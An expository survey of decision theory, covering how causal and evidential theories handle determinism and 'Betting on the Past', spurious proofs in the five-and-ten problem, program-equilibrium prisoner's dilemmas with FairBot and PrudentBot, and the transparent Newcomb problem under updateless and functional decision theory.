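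But Kment shows that a small change to the bet brings the problem back. The proposition is now that yesterday's *actual* state, combined with whatever the laws are, determines that the agent takes Bet 2. Dorr's method keeps the laws fixed, so the truth of this proposition doesn't vary with the supposed act. Bet 1 therefore dominates again, even though the agent is certain to lose by taking it.

### Why a better rule for supposing won't help

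In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proved that no *suppositional* theory can give causal decision theorists everything they want. These theories value an act by averaging the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities on the supposition that the agent performs the act. EDT and the standard forms of CDT are suppositional.

Let D be a deterministic theory that the agent thinks is more likely true than false. Let H say that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, entails that the agent raises its hand now. The agent has the same beliefs in two problems:

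- **Betting on the laws:** Raising its hand affirms D and keeping it down denies D. The agent cares only about being right.
- **Newcomb on the past:** The agent gains a large amount if H is true and a small amount if it keeps its hand down.

In the second problem, keeping the hand down corresponds to taking both boxes, since it is better by the small amount whether or not H is true. Now write the probabilities under each supposition as follows:

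| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand up | *a* | *b* | 0 | *c* |
| Hand down | 0 | *d* | *e* | *f* |

The zeros mark contradictory combinations. Affirming D is better in the first problem only if *a* exceeds *d* + *f*. Keeping the hand down is better in the second problem, however large the prize for H, only if *a* + *b* is no greater than *d*. The second condition implies that *a* cannot exceed *d*, which contradicts the first.

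An agent that supposes its hand stays down can treat H as true only in worlds where D is false. If it keeps its opinion about the past fixed, it must doubt D more under that supposition, which makes denying D look good. Elga concludes that causal decision theorists must allow the agent to bet against its favourite theory, give up two-boxing in his second problem, or give up suppositional theories.

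Someone could choose the first option by holding that we influence the laws of nature. This is less strange than it sounds if laws are only summaries of everything that happens, including what we do. Most replies, though, try to keep the obvious view that we don't influence the laws.

### Refusing to evaluate the impossible acts

James Joyce replies by keeping both the past and the laws fixed, and accepts that this sometimes leaves the agent nothing to choose. As Sandgren and Williamson report, he argues that an agent whose states each entail a single act is engaged in an "epistemic exercise, not an agential one", because it can try to find out what it will do but isn't deciding. An agent in a deterministic world can still make a decision when the states leave the act open, as "rain" and "no rain" do for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The states "full" and "empty" in Newcomb's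 problem also leave the act open, so Joyce can still recommend taking both boxes there. In Betting on the Past, the payoffs depend on what the past determines, so the agent can't leave that information out of the states.

If an agent has some doubt about determinism, Joyce has it compare its acts on the assumption that facts outside its control do not determine its choice. Kment objects with a choice between two bets. The first wins $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. The second loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. An agent following Joyce's reasoning would choose the second bet to win the dollar, even if it were almost certain that determinism is true. This seems to me a serious problem, since the agent ignores the possibility it considers most likely, even though far more money depends on it.

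Sandgren and Williamson prefer to remove individual cells from the table. In their theory, Selective Causal Decision Theory, the agent ignores any combination of act and state that it knows would violate the actual laws, rescales the remaining probabilities for each act, and calculates causal expected utility as usual. In Betting on the Past, the agent removes "Bet 1 and P" and "Bet 2 and not P", so Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1. In the standard Newcomb problem, an agent that believes in determinism knows that the laws rule out some combinations but not which ones, so it removes none and takes both boxes.

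The drawback is that the theory needs a distinction that depends on how much the agent knows. Sandgren and Williamson leave open whether to remove a cell when the agent is only 99% confident that it would violate the laws. They consider requiring certainty, high confidence or knowledge. Their rule also implies that an agent should take one box if it knows that the laws guarantee a correct prediction, because it would then remove the same two cells that are missing for a perfect predictor. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon likewise doubts that their theory can yield two-boxing in every version of the problem.

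Kment gives a counterexample involving a coin that was tossed yesterday and had a 60% chance of landing tails. Bet 1 wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Either bet can win or lose without breaking a law, so Kment argues that Selective CDT removes nothing and favours Bet 1. But an agent certain of determinism knows that P is false if it takes Bet 1 and true if it takes Bet 2. Bet 1 therefore wins only if the coin landed heads, which is 40% likely, while Bet 2 wins if it landed tails, which is 60% likely.

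Selective CDT by itself also doesn't solve Betting on the Laws. Sandgren and Williamson later offered two additions. One is to deny that the case is a genuine decision. The other is to let the agent suppose an *impossible* world, where the past and the laws stay the same but the act differs. This holds fixed everything a causal decision theorist wants fixed, but the agent then has to reason about contradictions without drawing absurd conclusions.

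### Assuming that the act is possible

Kment also keeps the past and the laws fixed, but doesn't let the agent consider contradictory combinations. To evaluate an act, the agent assumes that the act is compatible with all the facts that its decision doesn't influence. It then asks how good the outcome would be, given those facts. This gives the same values as EDT if the agent is certain that the facts settle its act, and the same values as CDT if it is certain that they don't. If the agent is unsure, the value of an act is a weighted average of its EDT and CDT values.

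The agent therefore takes Bet 2 in Betting on the Past. In Newcomb's problem, it takes one box if it is certain that its act is predetermined, and both boxes if it is certain that its act is not predetermined.

This leaves very few cases in which the agent should take both boxes. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both, and that the predictor is 99% accurate whether or not the act is predetermined. Then one-boxing is the better choice if the agent is more than about 0.2% confident that its act is predetermined. Few people who have thought about physics could honestly claim to be more than 99.8% sure that the past doesn't determine what they do.

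Kment's theory also has an abrupt jump in what it recommends. The agent should take both boxes if it is certain that earlier facts give one of the acts a 99.99% chance without determining which act it performs, but only one box if it becomes certain that they do determine this. Kment replies that the jump is unsurprising, because becoming certain of predetermination abruptly changes what the agent should believe about the box when it assumes that a given act is possible.

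Kment's theory can even imply that an agent should deny laws it believes in. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that L is true and determines it to deny L, a 10% chance that L is true and determines it to affirm L, and a 30% chance that L is false and leaves both acts open. To evaluate affirming L, the agent sets aside the first possibility, so affirming has a 10/40, or 25%, chance of being correct. To evaluate denying L, it sets aside the second, so denying has a 30/90, or 33%, chance of being correct. The agent should therefore deny L despite being 70% confident that L is true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but it will not reassure anyone who rejected orthodox CDT for permitting bets against one's own beliefs.

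### Letting the problem decide what stays fixed

McNamara argues that the facts an agent should hold fixed vary from one decision to another. He points out that people judge "if Caesar had fought in Korea, he would have used nuclear weapons" true when the topic is modern weapons and false when it is ancient ones. He proposes that a decision problem likewise makes certain questions salient, and that the agent should hold the answers to those questions fixed. A suitable question must concern something the agent doesn't causally influence, and each of its possible answers must be compatible with every act. The second condition restores Savage's requirement that a state not settle which act the agent performs.

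In Newcomb's problem, the salient question is how much money is in the opaque box, so the agent takes both boxes. In Betting on the Laws, the salient question is whether L is true, so the agent affirms L. Betting on the Past is harder because it raises two questions, one about the ancient state and one about the laws, that lead to opposite bets. McNamara adds a way to combine such questions and argues that the agent should take Bet 2.

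His theory keeps two-boxing in the standard problem, but it needs an independent account of which questions are salient. Without one, we risk choosing whichever question gives the answer we already wanted. Elga mentioned this type of reply without endorsing it, and expected particular trouble from problems that combine a bet on the past with a bet on the laws.

Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, also defends CDT but attacks a different part of Elga's proof. The proof assumes that a causal decision theorist approaches Elga's two problems with the same initial probabilities and changes them only by supposing an act. Fusco argues that some of the changes can be evidential instead. She treats laws as predictors and draws on the fact that an agent's evaluation of its acts can change as it becomes more confident of performing one of them, as in Death in Damascus. Gallow's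 *Decision and Foreknowledge* makes a related argument about cases where agents foreknow the consequences of their choices. It holds that some of the difficulties are real but belong to our theories of supposition, not to CDT.

The replies can be compared for an agent that is certain of determinism but, in Newcomb's problem, doesn't know which combinations would break the laws:

| View | What stays fixed when the agent supposes an act | Betting on the Past | Standard Newcomb |
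| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDT with small miracles | The past | Bet 1 | Both boxes |
| CDT with Dorr's account | The laws and large-scale history | Bet 2 | Both boxes |
| Joyce | The past and the laws | No genuine decision | Both boxes |
| Sandgren and Williamson | The past, without cells known to break the laws | Bet 2 | Both boxes |
| Kment | The past and the laws | Bet 2 | One box |
| McNamara | The answers to the salient questions | Bet 2 | Both boxes |
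| EDT | Neither, except as far as the agent is certain of them | Bet 2 | One box |

Ahmed thinks of a decision as a choice between roads that were separate all along, rather than a fork where a shared past leads to different futures. Carlsmith, in *Can you control the past?*, similarly argues that an agent can "control" past events that it doesn't cause. A causal decision theorist will object that this confuses controlling the past with learning about it. But in Betting on the Past, an agent that ignores this kind of control will predictably lose a dollar.

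## How can a program compare actions when its code fixes which one it takes?

The agents in Ahmed's cases know that the past settles their act, but they don't know which act it settles on. A program that can read its own source code may be able to find out, because its code and input entail its output, and it has both before it chooses. To compare its options, it has to work out what would happen if a computation gave a logically impossible result. This kind of supposition is a *logical counterfactual*. Functional decision theory (FDT) requires one whenever an agent considers a different output of its decision function.

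*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which is a function from button presses to images on a screen, so he can try out different inputs in his head and pick the best. Emmy is part of the environment she wants to influence, so her choice is a fact about that environment, and she has not been given a function that takes her action as an input.

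### Five dollars or ten

In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. There is no predictor, and the agent knows everything about the bills. It should obviously take the $10.

Suppose the agent knows its own code well enough to be certain that it will take the $10. To evaluate taking the $5, evidential decision theory (EDT) has to condition on an act with probability zero, which means dividing zero by zero. Taking the $5 therefore has no defined value, so the agent can't compare it with taking the $10. An agent that was certain of taking the $5 would have the same problem evaluating the $10.

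Rabinowicz's weak thesis rules out such certainty during deliberation, but a perfect reasoner that knows its own code and input can't avoid it.

An agent can avoid the division by searching for proofs instead. Demski and Garrabrant's example consists of two short programs, a universe U and an agent A, that contain descriptions of each other's code:

```
U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5

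A():
    for a limited time, search for proofs of
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        for x and y in {0, 5, 10}
    if a proof with x > y turns up, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

The agent takes the $5 only if it can prove that the $5 pays more. If it searches long enough for a proof, it always finds one and takes the $5, although one would expect it to find none and take the $10.

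### How Löb's theorem leads to the smaller bill

The result depends on two facts about logic. The first is that the arrow in the code is weaker than "would lead to". "X → Y" is false only if X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X is false.

The second is Löb's theorem. Write □P for "there is a proof of P" in some formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The theorem says that if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P itself:

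□(□P → P) → □P

According to the theorem, a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. This is surprising, because we might expect a trustworthy system to be able to prove it for every statement.

Now let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that there is a proof of P.
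2. Given enough time, the agent finds it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
3. The universe then pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. The formal system can carry out steps 1 to 5 itself, because it has the code of both programs. It therefore proves □P → P.
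7. By Löb's theorem, it also proves P.
8. The agent finds this proof and takes the $5.

Every statement in this argument is true, including P, because the agent does leave the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof *spurious*. The agent rejects the $10 because it can prove that taking it has a low payoff, and it can prove this only because it rejects the $10. Giving the agent more time to think doesn't help, since a longer search is more likely to find the proof.

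Demski and Garrabrant admit that the example looks rigged, because the agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. An agent could instead look for any proofs of what each action pays, then take the better action. If it checks short proofs first, it quickly finds that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $10, so it takes the $10. But in a more complicated universe with provably the same payoffs, the legitimate proofs get longer while the spurious ones hardly do, so the agent may find a spurious proof first.

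*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) identifies the dangerous self-knowledge that the argument requires, which concerns the order in which such an agent searches for proofs. The step from "a proof exists" to "the agent will find it" works only if the agent knows that a proof of "the $10 pays $0" would come before any proof that it pays something else. If the argument didn't need this knowledge, it would work equally well with the bills swapped, and the system would contradict itself.

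### Uncertainty and exploration

The problem remains even if the chance of hardware failure keeps any real program from being certain what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong within that 95%. Also, a small probability of taking an action lets the agent calculate that action's expected value, but doesn't make the calculation sensible. Suppose an agent would take the $10 only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and that such damage would cost it $100. It then values taking the $10 at −$90 and takes the $5. Its estimate is accurate for the cases in which it takes the $10, but the machine is damaged in all of them, so the estimate doesn't measure what the bill is worth to a working machine.

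*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) also relies on uncertainty. Hoang divides an agent into a system that forms beliefs and a system that makes decisions, and assumes that the first never fully knows the second. This gives every option a well-defined expected value, but Hoang proves that it can't guarantee a good choice. For example, a predictor that knows the agent's beliefs could put a prize in whichever of ten boxes the agent thinks it has at most a 10% chance of choosing. The agent can work out which box this is, but it must still believe it has at least a 90% chance of choosing a different one.

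An agent could also try each act occasionally and learn from the results. For example, a rule could make the agent take a different act whenever it is too sure of what it will do. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent with this rule would eventually take the $10 and see that it gets $10.

Demski and Garrabrant's counterexample is a job interview for a security guard. The interviewer wants someone who won't steal, and is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's code. An occasional random theft might be profitable, since the interviewer can't foresee it or may excuse it as an anomaly. But an applicant with a policy of stealing wouldn't get the job, so an agent that learns from its random thefts will overestimate the value of stealing. Such experiments measure the results of an act when nobody could have predicted it, which is roughly the quantity that causal decision theory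 (CDT) uses.

### Acting against any proof of one's own act

Vladimir Nesov proposed a fix that doesn't use randomness. The agent first checks whether its formal system proves that it will not take some action. If so, it takes that action immediately. A proof that the agent won't take the $10 would then make it take the $10, so the system would have proved something false. If the system is *sound*, meaning that it proves only truths, no such proof exists. The agent therefore can't use one to conclude that taking the $10 pays $0.

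This is the "chicken rule", from the phrase "playing chicken with the universe". Benson-Tilsen shows that something like it is unavoidable for agents that go through the possible payoffs of each act in a fixed order and record the first one they can prove. The only order that guarantees the best act starts with the highest possible payoff for every act. If such an agent proved that it won't take an act, it would credit that act with the highest payoff, because anything follows from a false assumption. It would then take the act, as it would under the chicken rule, unless another act really did pay as much.

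Benson-Tilsen isn't satisfied with the rule, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its code. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities, because taking any act whose probability is zero may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal.

The rule also doesn't remove every misleading implication. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe where act 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while any other act pays 5. Mathematicians are confident that it is consistent, so act 1 looks better. But consider an agent that takes act 1 only if it can prove, in Peano arithmetic, that act 1 pays 10:

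1. Suppose the agent takes act 1. Then it has found such a proof.
2. Peano arithmetic can also confirm that the agent takes act 1, so it proves that the payoff is 10, and hence that Peano arithmetic is consistent.
3. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can prove its own consistency only if it is *in*consistent.
4. So Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, and act 1 pays 0.

The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove "if I take act 1, I get 0", and it chooses the act that gives 5. The chicken rule isn't triggered, because a proof that the agent won't take act 1 would amount to a proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove if it is consistent.

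### Newcomb's problem as a program

Newcomb's problem needs only a slightly longer universe. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* writes it as a program that runs the agent's code twice, once to fill the boxes and once to pay out. Let 1 stand for taking one box and 2 for taking both:

```
U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A() = 1, otherwise 0        (prediction)
    return box2 if A() = 1, otherwise box1 + box2   (choice)
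```

The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "A() = a → U() = u", up to some maximum length, and then returns the action with the highest *u* it found. Both calls to A() must give the same answer, so the agent can easily prove, without looking at its own code, that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. It therefore takes one box.

Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (UDT is updateless decision theory) removes the length limit, an arbitrary number unrelated to the problem. The agent has an *oracle*, an imaginary device that reports whether a statement has any proof, and it begins with the chicken rule. Slepnev shows that this agent finds no misleading payoffs. Suppose the system proved that taking one box pays $42. It also proves that taking one box pays $1,000,000. These payoffs contradict each other, so the system would prove that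 the agent doesn't take one box. By the chicken rule, the agent would then take one box, and the system would have proved a falsehood, which a sound system can't do.

Anyone who trusts the formal system can therefore prove that this agent takes one box. The agent can't prove it within the system, because the argument assumes the system is sound. So even though the program is deterministic and has all of its own code, its formal system can't rule out either act before the agent chooses.

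The proof works because "A() = 1" is a statement about both calls, so when the agent supposes a different choice, it also supposes a different prediction. A causal decision theorist would change only the second call, hold the first fixed, and find that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. The program shows that a deterministic agent can coherently reason its way to one box, but it doesn't refute two-boxing, because it doesn't show that the agent *should* evaluate both calls together.

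Suppose the agent explores at random, so that each call has an independent 1% chance of returning the opposite of its usual act. If the agent usually takes both boxes, the opaque box is full 1% of the time, whatever the second call returns. One-boxing then averages $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so the agent learns to keep taking both. If the two calls always deviated together, one-boxing would pay $1,000,000 every time. Slepnev objects in the discussion below his post that randomising works as intended only if the copies of the agent share their random numbers, which is unrealistic in problems like the prisoner's dilemma.

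Proof search also has an advantage over methods that need a diagram of the problem. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, point out that nobody has to tell the agent where it is in the environment. If the predictor runs a differently written program that provably gives the same output, the agent can discover this by deduction, so the modeller doesn't have to draw the agent's boundary in advance. But the method gives no guidance when the agent can't prove what outcome an action leads to, for example against an opponent that copies the agent's act 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise.

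Replacing proofs with probabilities brings the original difficulty back. A comment on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes a universe where act 1 yields 1,000 and act 2 yields 5. The agent is 99% confident that if it takes act 1, it gets 1, and that if it takes act 2, it gets 5, so it takes act 2. Both statements are then true, the first because the agent doesn't take act 1. An agent can therefore have accurate beliefs about every such statement and still choose badly.

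### Why the problem looks easy from outside

The answer to the five-and-ten problem is obvious to anyone who reads it. Demski and Garrabrant say this is because the reader, like whoever states the problem, can insert one agent, see that it takes the $5, and replace it with a better one. The reader has already divided the universe into an agent and surroundings in which other agents could be placed, which is "most of the work". The agent inside the universe can't observe how the universe would respond to a different agent.

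*Embedded vs. External Decision Problems* draws a similar distinction. An updateless agent always takes one box in Newcomb's problem, so it makes little sense to ask what that agent would have won by taking two. Someone outside the problem can compare it with agents that take both boxes.

Evaluating a program from outside doesn't help if the evaluator uses the wrong method. Soares and Fallenstein imagine three acts, High, Med and Low, which pay 3, 2 and 1, and a program that always returns Low. An evaluator uses proof search to find the best act for this program, starting with the highest payoff. The program provably never returns Med, so "if it returns Med, it gets 3" is provable, even though Med pays 2. If the evaluator considers Med before High, it will recommend Med. Starting with the highest payoff protected an agent that was evaluating itself, because the agent could act against the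 proof, but this program will return Low whatever the evaluator concludes.

The evaluator could compare different programs instead of supposing that one program behaves differently. Benson-Tilsen notes that this gives correct evaluations if the payoff depends only on the act, so it is enough for the five-and-ten problem. But it doesn't capture the kind of agent Benson-Tilsen wants to study, which uses logic to recognise copies of itself and acts on the consequences.

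### Do these suppositions need a foundation?

Some people think the search for correct logical counterfactuals is a mistake. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes a view it calls *counterfactual nonrealism*, which holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. There are only facts about what the agent does and observes. Before it acts, several actions seem possible to the agent only because it doesn't know which one it will take. An observer with more computing power might already have ruled one of them out.

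Demski and Garrabrant accept that counterfactuals may be subjective, but reply that this doesn't explain how people reliably take the $10. I think this is a good reply. Nonrealism explains how a deterministic agent can consider two acts, but the five-and-ten agent already does that. It goes wrong because it relies on a bad "if" statement about one of them, and nonrealism alone doesn't determine which "if" statements an agent should use. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* suggests restricting them so that an agent doesn't infer what an option is worth from the fact that it takes that option.

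The essay that describes nonrealism ultimately favors another view, *policy-dependent source code*. Suppose a robot reads its code, which is A, and takes the $10. On this view, if it had taken the $5, its code would have been different, so it would not have read A. The robot can therefore consider taking the $5 without contradiction. A proof that code A returns a certain act also implies nothing about what the other act would pay, because a robot that took the other act wouldn't have code A.

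A program's own code fits the working definition of an observation, since the program has it before acting and can respond to it. But on this view the agent can't hold its code fixed while it compares its acts, even though EDT and CDT both hold observations fixed.

A reply to the essay argues that this only moves the problem. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that turning left yields 10 and turning right yields 5. To evaluate turning right, it has to imagine having code that turns right despite this experience. Such code might be most likely in a very different world, perhaps one where turning right yields 100. The agent would then turn right for a reason unrelated to its actual situation. The essay's author answers that imagining a perfect optimiser whose code picks the worse option is even stranger. Even if so, the objection stands, because a less strange supposition can still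 lead the agent to choose badly.

### Programs that read each other's code

In prisoner's dilemma tournaments between programs, the model includes the agents' complete code. The announcement *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament* gives a sample entry that runs its opponent's code to see whether it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Other entries were more intricate, but according to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three of the 21 entries ignored their opponents' code and acted randomly. The winner, by Margaret Sy, scored 39 points and was more likely to defect than to cooperate. One small tournament is weak evidence about which strategies are best, but the results suggest that having an agent's code is much easier than using it well.

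The simplest way for a program to use its opponent's code is to cooperate only if that code is identical to its own. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot. It never cooperates with a defector, but two CliqueBots defect against each other if their code differs even trivially. Simulating the opponent is more flexible, but two programs that simulate each other never finish.

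Barasz and colleagues therefore study FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection also seems consistent with their rule. Let C be the statement that both cooperate. If C is provable, then each FairBot can prove that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and C is true. The proof system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves C, and both programs cooperate. This holds even if the two programs are written differently or in different programming languages.

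This is the same kind of argument that made the agent take the $5. In both cases, a program acts when it finds a certain proof, and by acting it makes the proved statement true. The programmer's choice of trigger determines which statement comes true. If each of two programs instead defected if and only if it could prove that the other defects, the same reasoning would show that both defect.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect. PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot meets this second condition but CooperateBot doesn't, so PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot. For the second proof, PrudentBot needs a stronger system that assumes Peano arithmetic is consistent. This is because FairBot defects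 against a defector when it finds no proof that the defector cooperates, and Peano arithmetic can't prove that no such proof exists without proving its own consistency.

Real programs can't search through infinitely many proofs. Barasz and colleagues note that versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length give the same results if the limit is high enough, and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) develops such a version. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the unlimited theorem to argue that a pair of FairBots is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player could gain by submitting a different program. If one player submits a program that defects against FairBot, FairBot defects too.

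Barasz and colleagues compare this game to Newcomb's problem. Each program is both an agent and a predictor, since FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Even a causal decision theorist can submit FairBot, because the choice of program causally affects how the opponent responds. But the programmer makes that choice from outside the game, and can compare FairBot with other programs. Once the game starts, FairBot has no options to compare and only searches for a proof.

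## What does an agent learn by seeing a prediction of its own choice?

A program that reads its opponent's code may be able to prove what the opponent will do. Newcomb's predictor can similarly foresee the agent's choice, but in the standard version the agent chooses before learning the prediction. In the *transparent Newcomb problem*, the agent can see into both boxes, so it learns the prediction before choosing.

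Allan Gibbard and William Harper described an early version of the transparent Newcomb problem in 1978. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) quotes their description, in which the subject takes the contents of the opaque box, learns what they are, and only then decides whether to take the other $1,000. Greene also adapts a retelling by Joyce, in which a psychologist stops the agent on the way to the bank and offers a $1,000 bill. He says that last Friday he deposited $1,000,000 in the agent's account if he expected the agent to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected the agent to accept it. In the transparent version, he also tells the agent whether he made the deposit. The question is whether an agent that knows the million is already in the bank should turn down another thousand.

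Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) both recommend accepting the bill. EDT now conditions on the observed deposit, so refusing the bill can't be further good news about it. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* adds that an evidential agent who sees a full box would sooner conclude that the predictor had made its first mistake than doubt its own eyesight.

An argument for taking one box therefore needs a different basis. The computer scientist Gary Drescher offered one in his 2006 book *Good and Real*. According to a review of the same title, he thinks it can be rational to act for the sake of something the agent knows is already true. The reviewer did not find this intuitive, at least on a first reading. Greene notes that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius calls people who take one box here "insane".

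### Two rules for filling the box

In the standard problem, it makes no difference whether the predictor forecasts the agent's act or its policy, because the agent has nothing to respond to. Once the agent can see the contents, two rules for filling the second box lead to different problems:

- *The plain rule:* the predictor puts in the million if it predicts that the agent will take one box. Schwarz states the problem this way.
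- *The conditional rule:* the predictor puts in the million if it predicts that the agent would take one box on seeing that the million is there. Yudkowsky and Soares use this rule and credit the problem to Drescher.

The agent has four policies. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* calls an agent a "conformist" if it takes one box only when the second box is full, and a "rebel" if it takes one box only when the second box is empty. The other two policies are to take one box whatever the agent sees and to take both whatever it sees. With a perfect predictor, the outcomes are:

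| Policy | Plain rule | Conditional rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always one box | Full, $1,000,000 | Full, $1,000,000 |
| Always both | Empty, $1,000 | Empty, $1,000 |
| One box only if full (conformist) | Either full, $1,000,000, or empty, $1,000 | Full, $1,000,000 |
| One box only if empty (rebel) | No consistent outcome | Empty, $0 |

Under the plain rule, a rebel makes every prediction false. If the predictor fills the box, the rebel sees the million and takes both boxes. If the predictor leaves it empty, the rebel takes only the empty box. More insight into the rebel wouldn't help the predictor. The policy is simple enough for a machine with a light sensor to follow.

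A conformist causes the opposite problem, because it makes either prediction true. The predictor will be right whether or not it fills the box, so its accuracy doesn't determine whether the conformist leaves with $1,000,000 or $1,000.

Allowing the predictor some errors doesn't solve this. MacDermott and colleagues point out that even a purely statistical claim about its accuracy is false of a rebel. The claim is that the box is full in 99% of the cases where the agent takes one box and empty in 99% of the cases where it takes both, but for a rebel both figures are zero.

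The philosopher Christopher Meacham avoided the contradiction by stipulating that agents may not follow such policies, but an agent could easily follow one. Excluding rebels also doesn't settle what happens to conformists. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* instead gives the predictor a default, such as leaving the box empty, for any agent whose policy doesn't settle the matter. Conformists then get $1,000. Rebels one-box when they see the empty box, so the predictor is wrong about them.

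The conditional rule solves both problems because it makes the contents depend on only one of the agent's responses. Each policy specifies one response to seeing a full box, and that response doesn't depend on what the predictor then does. MacDermott and colleagues generalise this into the principle that decision problems should be designed so that an accurate prediction depends on the agent's decision rule and not on its decision. If the agent could see a prediction that depended on its decision, the graph would contain a loop.

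The conditional rule also changes what it means for the predictor to be right. The predictor leaves the box empty for rebels, who then take only one box. This isn't a mistake, because a rebel would have taken both on seeing the million. But nobody observes how an agent who finds the box empty would have responded to a full one, so an ordinary record of forecasts and choices can't directly confirm the predictor's accuracy about such agents.

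*Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* points out that if the predictor is perfect, an agent that takes both boxes could never see the million, so only one-boxing is consistent with seeing a full box. Comparing one-boxing with two-boxing in that situation therefore requires dropping one of the problem's assumptions. A predictor that is right 99% of the time avoids this difficulty, since a few two-boxers do see the million.

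### What the policies earn

Suppose that the predictor uses the conditional rule and is right about 99% of agents, whatever their policy. The average payoffs are:

- Always both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000
- One box only if full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Always one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- One box only if empty: 0.99 × $0 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010

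In MacDermott and colleagues' comparison, an agent that follows CDT or EDT takes both boxes whatever it sees and averages $11,000. If it could bind itself in advance to take one box when it sees the million, it would average $990,010. The last $10 comes from the cases where the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty and the agent takes the $1,000.

Both sides appeal to a pattern that these averages don't show. Suppose there are 1,000 conformists and 1,000 agents that always take both boxes. On average, 990 of the conformists see a full box and 10 see an empty one, while 10 of the two-boxers see a full box and 990 see an empty one. When the box is full, a two-boxer gets $1,001,000 and a conformist gets $1,000,000. When it is empty, each gets $1,000. The two-boxers therefore do at least as well as the conformists whatever they see, but they average $979,010 less because they rarely see a full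 box.

People who think the agent should take both boxes compare the payoffs of agents that see the same thing, while those who think it should take one compare each policy's average payoff. The second group counts the chance of seeing a full box as part of what a policy achieves.

### Choosing a policy before looking

In 2009, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed a decision theory that formalises the comparison of averages. An *updateless* agent picks the policy that is best as judged before it observes anything, then takes the action that policy prescribes for what it sees. It doesn't use its observations to revise the probabilities with which it evaluates policies.

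In most decisions this makes no difference. Write *π* for a policy, *π*(*o*) for the act it assigns to observation *o*, and *U*(*o*, *a*) for the expected utility of responding to *o* with act *a*. Ordinarily, the value of a policy is

V(*π*) = Σ P(*o*) × *U*(*o*, *π*(*o*)),

where the sum runs over the possible observations. Someone who is deciding whether to carry an umbrella might see clouds or a clear sky. The policy has no effect on the sky, and what the person would do under clouds doesn't change how a walk under a clear sky turns out. Each term of the sum can therefore be as large as possible independently of the others. The person can plan for both skies in advance, or look first and choose then, and will do the same thing either way.

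In the transparent Newcomb problem, the probability of each observation depends on the policy. P(full) is 0.99 if *π*(full) is "one box" and 0.01 if *π*(full) is "both". Choosing the act with the best payoff for each observation therefore no longer yields the highest expected payoff overall.

MacDermott and colleagues emphasise that an updateless agent has to both evaluate rules instead of acts and stop conditioning on its observation. In the causal version, an agent that makes only one of these changes still takes both boxes. If it compares rules but treats the box as full, the best rule is to take both boxes when the box is full. If it stops conditioning on seeing the million but intervenes only on its act, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, as in the standard problem.

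Yudkowsky and Soares build a similar idea into functional decision theory (FDT). A CDT agent that observes *x* conditions its model of the world on having observed *x*. An FDT agent instead intervenes on the output of its decision function for the input *x*, so it learns from the observation which output it is choosing. In front of a full box, it asks what its function should return for the input "full". The predictor has already considered what the function would return for that input, so returning "one box" goes with a full box and returning "both" goes with an empty one.

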